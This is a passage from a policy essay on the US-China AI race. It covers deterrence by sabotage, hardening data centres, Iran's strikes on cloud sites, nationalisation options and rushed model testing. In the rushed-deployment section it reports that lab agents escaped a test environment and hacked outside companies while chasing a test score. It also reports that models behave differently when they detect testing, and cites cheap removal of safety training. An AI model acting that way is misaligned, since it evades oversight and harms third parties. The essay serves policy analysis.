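Writing for IAPS, Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely at roughly 70%. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does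 not back down, which matters at least as much as the 25% when deciding whether to rely on MAIM.

### Riding out an attack

RAND's researchers have since proposed alternatives that reverse MAIM's advice about vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The rideout strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

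Michael Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds a formal American commitment not to attack Chinese AI projects. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI facilities. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could strike first without the other retaliating. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike first successfully.

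In the worked example, stronger defences lower *q* and dispersal raises *c*, and either can make an attack pointless. Countering a rival's weapons lowers *L*. If the follower could be confident of keeping at least 0.3 after the shift, it would lose at most 0.2, and an attack with a *c* of 0.2 would never be worthwhile, even if it were sure to succeed. But the follower needs this confidence, and making American data centres more resilient does nothing to convince Beijing that China will still be secure once the United States has superintelligence. China would have to build its own defences, and Americans who wanted to restrain Beijing by threatening sabotage would not welcome them.

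Hardening takes years, and a rival might see the construction as preparation for a dash to superintelligence and attack before it was complete. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. If he is right, there is time to build defences and little reason to strike. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a country's small lead into an overwhelming one within a few months, the argument for MAIM describes the danger more accurately, though MAIM is not necessarily the right remedy.

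### If China were ahead

In most of this literature, the United States leads and China considers an attack. CNAS's paper on AGI and the superpowers also covers the reverse. It advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The options include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Jacob Stokes, the paper's author, said at an event the week after it came out that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He has acknowledged that American spies have not for decades been organised to gather technological secrets. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

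Officials can run an exercise without planning to attack, and they might well learn how poor their options are. They would have to say which buildings to hit, how they would know that China was close, and what they would do after China retaliated. A Chinese planner in the original scenario would face the same questions, so the exercise would also help officials judge, with little effort, how plausible that scenario is. It would also reveal a double standard in some American arguments. Anyone who thinks China would be mad to bomb a data centre in Tennessee should explain why it would be sensible for the United States to bomb one in Inner Mongolia, and the same goes for theft.

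### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On Sunday 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that roughly 60 services were disrupted. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

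*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the Fars News Agency, Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of it. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 American companies, and two days later they claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain. *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the Guards described the claimed strikes as a response to the killing of Iranians, aimed at "disabling the terror machine".

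The first strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting caused more damage, according to the Associated Press report by Kelvin Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to stop intruders, not strikes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole data centre offline, so an attacker doesn't need to hit the computers.

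Amazon first said that recovery in the UAE was making progress, but by the end of April it expected the work to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September it gave up on part of the recovery. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) confirms that some customers have permanently lost data.

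These strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, which supports one of MAIM's assumptions. They are much weaker evidence that a state would attack one to prevent a launch. Iran was already at war, so hitting Amazon added little to the retaliation it faced (in the example's terms, its *c* was close to zero). Its targets were in small neighbouring states within range of its drones, and it was trying to hurt an enemy's current operations. A peacetime Chinese strike on Tennessee would differ in all these respects. IAPS makes the related point that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China over Taiwan.

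An attack would also do different damage to a laboratory than to a bank. A laboratory can keep copies of its model weights in several places, so a strike on one site need not destroy a model. It would lose the chips, the building and the months needed to replace them. That would slow its research, but the system it was about to launch could still run elsewhere.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If what happened to Amazon leads other countries to harden their data centres against drones and ordinary wars, MAIM's condition that states leave them exposed will be hard to maintain, whatever those states think about superintelligence.

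### Machines on foreign soil

A foreign state would find it very hard to capture a data centre in Virginia or Tennessee. Its soldiers would have to invade a nuclear power, hold the site and keep the electricity on. A state willing to attack the United States would find it far easier to destroy the machines. Only the American government could readily take over a data centre on American soil.

An American company's data centre abroad is exposed to seizure by the host government, which commands the police and usually has power over the electricity supply and the borders. That government could take over the site without firing a shot, perhaps by citing an emergency or a tax dispute. A new government could do the same after a coup, and a neighbouring country's army could also seize the site. The company could sue, and the US government could threaten sanctions or send troops, but only after the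 computers had been taken.

This has happened with other expensive machines. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia let the airlines register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them, and the owners lost control of more than 400 planes. Russia could use the planes without knowing how to build them, as a state could with seized chips.

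Computing capacity abroad could become large. Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and Amazon has committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia, according to Kahn. A site as big as Colossus 2 in Tennessee has as much computing capacity as 18 of Huawei's data centres at Horinger. Seizing a site that size would transfer its capacity from the leader to a rival, which neither stealing weights nor bombing can do. China would gain more than most other rivals because chips are its main shortage.

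China could gain access without sending an army, because a host country that had fallen out with Washington could rent the captured machines to Chinese companies or quietly let Chinese engineers into the building. The UAE has strong reasons not to do this, since it depends on the United States for its security and for the next generation of chips. Those reasons would matter less if its rulers came to believe that the current generation was enough to decide who rules the world.

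The seizure might also expose the model. A data centre that serves customers has to hold the model's weights, and a host with unlimited time and physical access is a much more dangerous attacker than a remote hacker. Encryption would help if the keys stayed in the United States, but a running model's weights are in the chips' memory, and commercial chips are not built to withstand someone who can take them apart. The safest course is to keep the best models at home and run older ones abroad. A company could also design its overseas machines to stop working without regular authorisation from home, though the host would have good reason to object to foreigners being able to shut them down.

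Taiwan's chip factories would be harder for China to use, even if it captured them intact. They depend on foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable its equipment in Taiwan remotely. An invasion would therefore be more likely to deprive the United States of chips than to supply China with them, though that might be enough for a rival that only wanted to avoid coming second.

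## Nationalisation and weaker forms of state control

The US government can take control of an American laboratory far more easily than any foreign state can, and people often cite foreign rivals as a reason for it to do so. Nationalisation means government ownership or direct command of the laboratories, but many proposals called nationalisation would give the government less control than that. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest.

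| Option | What the government does | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory security standards | Sets rules for protecting models and checks that companies follow them | Mostly a new law from Congress |
| Protection and vetting | Shares intelligence, helps guard sites, investigates staff | Existing rules for contractors that do classified work |
| Contracts and equity stakes | Attaches conditions to its purchases, or owns shares | The company's agreement |
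| Direction under emergency law | Orders a company to put government work first | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| State-run project | Owns or commands the work itself | A new law and money from Congress |

The order is rough because a government can own part of a company without controlling it. A government with 5% of the shares may have less influence than one that must approve the company's model releases. An option's importance to the scenario depends on whether it makes theft harder, slows or speeds up development, concentrates power, or alarms the rival.

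### Beating a rival or restraining companies

Some advocates of state control want the United States to get AGI before China, or at least to stop China from stealing it. Others think the companies are too dangerous or too rich to be left alone, and would think so even if China had no AI industry.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman belongs to the second group. In his column of 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not own. He also attacked a draft bill from Anthropic. As he reads it, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. In August, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that public ownership could align the models with democratic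 values instead of corporate profits.

Advocates who want state control in order to win a race need an institution that is fast and secretive, with few people who can veto decisions, while those who want to restrain companies need one that is open and lets outsiders stop a launch. An agency built for one of these jobs would probably do the other badly, so an advocate who promises both should explain which would take priority.

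Adam Thierer rejects nationalisation for either purpose in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft". He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition, and would have officials choose which firms to support and which technical ideas to develop. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

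Thierer's argument is convincing for products, because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. It is weaker for preventing theft, because competition discourages each laboratory from slowing down to protect its weights. But a security standard for every frontier laboratory might meet his own test, since it would be a general rule.

### Compulsory security standards

Congress could require any company with a frontier model to reach a given security level and let inspectors check. The law would have to be fairly explicit, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework and ruled out compulsory licences before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*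 (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role, and proposed a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In practice the government has gone further than the June order suggests. That same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action took two of America's most capable models, apparently Mythos and Fable, offline worldwide for 18 days in June. By October the administration had another framework, which Conner (2026) called a de facto licensing system in *The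 Many Open Questions*. Because the framework was unpublished, outsiders did not know which models it covered.

None of this does much about spies, because they operate outside the export licensing system. It does concentrate power, because companies cannot easily challenge secret rules and Congress cannot easily oversee them. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already criticising the administration's approach as "ad hoc" in August, when the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

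*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more orderly system, in which government agencies and the national laboratories would define hazard levels for models and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories, and a company that hid a known risk would face legal consequences. The proposal mainly aims to restrain companies, but the examiners could also check whether model weights were protected from theft.

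Standards like these would slow research, but they would slow every American laboratory at once. They would alarm Beijing less than the stronger options.

The law can sensibly demand only so much of a company. American nuclear power plants must be able to fight off armed intruders, but federal rules do not require their owners to design them against attack by a foreign enemy. Defending against such an attack is the government's job. A laboratory facing a billion-dollar operation by a foreign intelligence service is in much the same position.

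### Protection and vetting

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November, addresses its proposals to the president, who can act sooner than Congress. In March 2025 CNAS (2025) had recommended that the government work with companies to raise security requirements at laboratories and data centres. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for models that companies have not yet launched, the kind at issue in Harris's scenario.

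The government knows things that no company can find out on its own. An intelligence agency may learn from an intercepted message that a particular engineer is working for a foreign service, or that someone has tampered with a shipment of servers. The agency can warn the company without the government owning any part of it.

Vetting is legally harder. The government grants security clearances to people who need classified information, usually because their employer has a government contract. A laboratory's weights are not classified merely because they are valuable. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. Congress has not passed anything similar for AI.

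A company cannot freely copy the government's vetting methods either. A 1988 law stops most private employers from giving staff lie-detector tests, and a firm that decided on its own initiative to hire only US citizens could break anti-discrimination law. A federal contract or a new statute can provide exceptions. A laboratory that adopts full vetting therefore tends to end up doing defence work, even if its owners did not intend to.

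State control may also come late. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. The public evidence does not establish this, but if the claim is even partly true, investigators would have to examine people who already know the most valuable secrets.

Strict vetting also drives away talent. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of communist ties. It held him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. A laboratory that dismissed its Chinese researchers today would keep some spies out, but the researchers might take to China the unwritten knowledge that is hardest to steal.

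### Contracts and equity stakes

An agency that buys AI services can write security conditions into the contract. This needs no new law, but it binds only a company that wants the business, and a government that stops buying loses its influence as a customer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026).

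On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under the plan being discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025. Tech Times cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic was not in talks. On 10 June Trump said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public". According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had proposed a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

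Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called that a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies (Ma, 2026). Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, told fellow executives that the people who wanted to nationalise their companies had momentum, which he connected with anger about layoffs (Fortune, 2026). Neither his explanation nor Trump's talk of enriching the public has much to do with Chinese theft.

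A donated stake raises few constitutional problems. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, mostly by converting grants into shares. But officials generally have to pay money they receive into the Treasury, and only Congress can authorise spending it, so Trump could not hand out dividends without Congress. Taking half of a company against its owners' will would be harder, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Half of OpenAI would cost $426 billion at its March valuation. Sanders's supporters could call the transfer a tax payable in shares, but the courts might not agree.

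A 5% stake would give the government a reason to care about the share price, which a safety rule or a delayed launch could lower, without making the company's servers more secure. Critics cited by Tech Times see a conflict of interest when a state both regulates companies and profits from them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that companies would give up shares because they expected to gain more from favourable policies. On balance, small stakes would probably speed up deployment.

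A government can take a stake in a company for control instead of income. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government got a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto the sale of model weights or the location of data centres. This would do more for security than a 5% share of the profits, but it would also give whoever is president much more power over the company.

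### Orders under emergency law

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Its first part lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other orders. Defence orders carry one of two ratings, and those rated DX come before all others. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and collect information about industry.

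In early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. It's unclear whether that would have worked. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier may turn down an order for a product it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a model without its usual safeguards. The government could have replied that it wanted an existing product on different terms. No court has settled whether the Act can force a company to retrain a model.

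Ackerman goes much further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a follow-up to his column, he corrects readers who thought he wanted to buy out the owners. He writes that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act "can be the lever".

The Act is poorly suited to that. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952 President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills without statutory authority, to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders, but it was written for factories supplying the armed forces and requires fair compensation. Ackerman would need a new statute, which would still be subject to the Fifth Amendment.

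The same amendment makes timing important, because compensation normally follows market value. Taking over a laboratory after a crash, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would cost far less than taking one over just before a world-changing launch. In Harris's scenario, the government would therefore be nationalising at about the most expensive moment.

Used within its limits, the Act could help one laboratory by putting its chip orders ahead of its competitors'. It does little directly about theft, but it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, with some protection from antitrust suits, and laboratories could use one to tighten security together. The wider danger is that one official decides what counts as national defence, without a new vote in Congress each time. A rival would also notice if the United States put AI on a war footing.

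### A state-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that US officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI by about 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars.

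He thinks, first, that a private company probably cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, because that takes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only the state can supply. His second argument is that a superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he would rather leave it to an elected government, under laws that have lasted for centuries, than to a chief executive or a non-profit board. He also doubts that companies racing each other would give up any of their lead for safety. In a crisis, someone would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China caught up.

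Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, and that the project need not be literal nationalisation but might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nevertheless reads him as calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. The text supports both readings, since Aschenbrenner also calls the project the only sane option. That judgement is separate from the forecast, which could come true even if the project were unwise.

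In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of its 32 recommendations. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It spelled out two actions: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating to give them priority access to the supplies they needed. The Manhattan Project was run by the state, but this proposal was mostly a large subsidy. Neither action would transfer a laboratory to the state, and neither deals with security or safety.

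Congress has not set up such a programme. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about the proposal in February 2025, when the new administration and Congress both favoured a light touch. That November the Commission asked Congress for a major initiative on quantum technology (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). Schriver now chairs the Commission and Kuiken is vice-chair, but USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has no chapter on an AGI project. From the report's 30 recommendations, Radio Free Asia highlighted AI proposals on security reviews of Chinese open models and limits on chip exports.

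Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools through the Department of Energy's laboratories but does not put the government in charge of building AGI.

Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. The US government is more involved in 2026 than in 2024, with export licences for models and talk of shares, but the leading laboratories are still separate companies. Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but Futurism quotes him as saying that nationalisation is not "super likely on the current trajectory".

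A merger would reduce the number of targets for thieves. If three equally advanced laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project with the same security would have a 20% chance. But spies would concentrate on it, and one success would give them the methods of all three laboratories. Klaus Fuchs passed details of the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union despite the project's military guards and remote site.

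A project might also lose more time than it saved. If moving people, getting them security clearances and combining their computers halted progress for three months, and pooled resources then made research 25% faster, the project would take 15 months from the start of the merger to catch up with where the separate companies would have been. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a merger just before a launch would use up almost half the lead before it brought any benefit. A merger that began years earlier could save time overall, and Aschenbrenner wants an early start for this reason. He notes, though, that the Manhattan Project was slow to begin. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, and the full effort started only in December 1941.

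*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes government control and considers how to make it safer. Its priorities include continually checking whether the project is on track to be able to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and keeping the option to abandon rapid development. That option would be hard to preserve if Congress had funded the project to win a race.

The strongest objection to nationalisation is that it concentrates power. Aschenbrenner relies on American institutions to restrain the government, including generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet he notes in a footnote that a chief executive attempting a coup would not need the laboratory's employees, because AI would already do most of their work. A president could likewise do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders if AI can replace them, and one of the oldest checks on government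 would disappear. A merger would also have removed the rival companies that could raise the alarm. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, which would help but would not give anyone outside the executive the power to switch the system off.

### Whether a crash project would provoke sabotage

A state project could also provoke the attack it was meant to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it assumes that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of extinction, without trying to prevent it.

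The condition for a preventive attack, *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, shows why. A crash programme would raise *p* by persuading Beijing that the United States was more likely to get superintelligence, and *L* by persuading it that the United States meant to use superintelligence against China. It would also raise *q*, because putting the best researchers and chips in one place would make sabotage more effective. Suppose that when several companies are competing, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, *L* is 0.4 and the downside of attacking (*c*) is 0.2. The left side is 0.1, so China would not gain by attacking. If the project raises *p* to 0.8, *q* to 0.7 and *L* to 0.5, the left side becomes 0.28, and China would gain by attacking.

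A government that cannot measure its rival's models may rely heavily on visible signs of intent. If Congress gave a project trillions of dollars, the military made it a top priority and the country's best researchers worked in a guarded compound, the intent would be hard to misread. A project that large could hardly be kept secret, and it would look worse if the government tried to hide it and word leaked.

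There are good reasons to doubt that nationalisation would make an attack more likely. An attack on a government site would be more likely to bring military retaliation than one on a company, which raises *c*. If *c* were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the attack in the example would no longer be worthwhile. A well-guarded project could also lower *q*, particularly if it kept its computers in several places. And Beijing might be just as frightened of a private company with a superintelligence, since it could expect, as Aschenbrenner does, that Washington would take control the next day.

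The last reply is strongest just before a launch and weakest years earlier, when a public crash programme might convince China that a race had begun. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, makes a related criticism of his national security framing, arguing that he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. There is little sign so far that the Commission's recommendation changed Chinese policy, but Congress never funded it, and funding would alarm China more than an advisory report.

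How the government described the project would matter too. It could protect the project against theft without promising to get AGI first, and leaving out that promise would give Beijing less reason to attack. But the guards, secrecy and concentration of chips would look much the same from outside either way, so Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the description.

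## Rushed deployment

A laboratory, or a government that has taken it over, can respond to an approaching rival by deploying its own system sooner. The easiest way to save time is to cut testing. Before a new model goes into wide use, staff check whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether it follows instructions when it seems to be unobserved, and whether people can get around its safeguards. They fix what they can and test again. A laboratory with an eight-month lead has time for this, because it can spend three months on tests and still be ahead.

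A laboratory can rush a model into *public release*, which gives customers access to it, or into *internal use*, where the laboratory uses it for its own projects, particularly building the next model. Outsiders can examine a product that was released too early, but they may never hear that a laboratory has rushed a model into internal use.

A laboratory that fears a foreign rival such as China has a reason to delay public releases, because copiers can train on a released model's answers. It also has a reason to hurry internal use, which speeds up research without giving copiers those answers. The laboratory could therefore look cautious from outside while it was rushing internally. *America First*, a newsletter essay, makes the related point that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside the companies.

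A lab's internal use of AI can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Harris assumed for the sake of argument that the machine would behave as intended, but these agents did not. The damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

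Short tests are also becoming less informative. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A model may therefore behave well for a few days only because it has recognised the test.

### How quickly waiting uses up a lead

Suppose a laboratory is eight months ahead and waits 90 days before using each of its next two generations of model. The two waits take about six months and cut its lead to about two months.

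If the rival stole the current weights just before the first wait and needed six weeks to get the copy running, the lead would be 42 days. The rival would catch up during the first wait and, if it then advanced at the leader's pace, would end the wait 48 days ahead.

The table gives the days of lead left after two waits. A negative number means that the rival is ahead.

| Lead at the start | Two 14-day waits | Two 60-day waits | Two 90-day waits |
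|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (after a theft) | 14 | −78 | −138 |
| 8 months | 215 | 123 | 63 |
| 12 months | 337 | 245 | 185 |

Eight months is within the six to nine months that David Sacks gave for the American lead in June 2026, when he warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the lead could be 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and cracked down on distillation. A 24-month lead would be long enough for eight 90-day waits.

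The table counts a wait as a complete stop, which overstates how far waiting sets a laboratory back, since the laboratory can continue research with its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate. Waits of 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waits of 14 days by 37, because the AI already in use is only slightly behind the one on hold. If that is right, waiting delays the leader less than the table implies, but it also leaves less extra time for safety.

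The theft row is also too pessimistic because the thief has the old generation, while the leader finishes its wait with a newer model ready to use. The thief probably has fewer chips too, and at half the leader's pace it would gain 24 days instead of 48. It might even pause to run its own tests.

The example also assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is. A laboratory that doesn't detect the theft will complete all 90 days of testing and may lose its lead without noticing. A rumour of theft could cause a rushed deployment as easily as a real theft, because a laboratory that wrongly believes a spy has taken its weights may skip tests it had time to run.

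### Running a stolen model without its safeguards

Only some of a model's safeguards are in its weights. A thief who takes only the weights gets a model trained to refuse certain requests, but not the safeguards that run as separate programs. These include filters that check questions and answers, and systems that watch for suspicious accounts or for agents doing things they shouldn't.

The thief can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In the 2023 paper *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers started with what a thief would have. A frontier model would cost more to retrain, but a state could easily afford it.

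Nobody has confirmed the theft of a frontier model by a state, so no public case shows what a state does with one. The closest parallel is open models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates have long worried about systems that people can download and customise until few guardrails are left.

A thief may want to remove a stolen model's refusals so it can use the model for hacking or weapons research, but removing them does not make the model obedient. If the original tends to break out of test environments, the copy will too, and the thief will run it without the laboratory's monitoring or records of past failures. The thief is also short of time, because a stolen copy goes out of date. If the copy stays useful for five months, a 90-day test would take more than half of that time.

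### Role play

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise on how American officials might react to a rival's bid for AGI. Participants advised an imaginary president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

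Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

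That last finding is the most relevant to rushed deployment, because somebody following normal procedures would ask whether the system was safe. But the exercise doesn't show that news of a rival changed anyone's mind, because everyone received the same news and they differed over what they thought AGI would do. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims, including the company's claim to have AGI, before relying on them.

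Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, lets players run companies and governments over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on its facilitators' experience of 43 games. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. These findings are their impressions, formed under rules that the game's designers chose. Players in both exercises also face no real consequences for being reckless or careful.

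### What companies and governments have done

There is better evidence that companies hurry because of other companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. That month it also revised its safety rules so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly. This provision does not mention China.

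In 2026 the most visible decisions were to delay. Axios reported that Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Anthropic postponed its next model's *pre-training* (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

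Anthropic used some of the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This complicates the trade-off in the table, because a delay that makes theft less likely may protect more of the lead than it uses up.

Competition seems to have limited Anthropic's caution. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although its chief executive recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. That explanation is plausible, because if Anthropic waits alone, it loses ground to OpenAI long before it loses any to China.

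The US government's record is mixed. Rendall and colleagues list the Trump administration among critics of AI regulation who point to the risk of losing ground to competitors, and its 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*. But the same administration loosened controls on chip sales to China, which they take as a sign that it has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. Its actions in June 2026 also took two of the country's most capable models offline for 18 days, which would have been hard to justify if it thought every week might be decisive.

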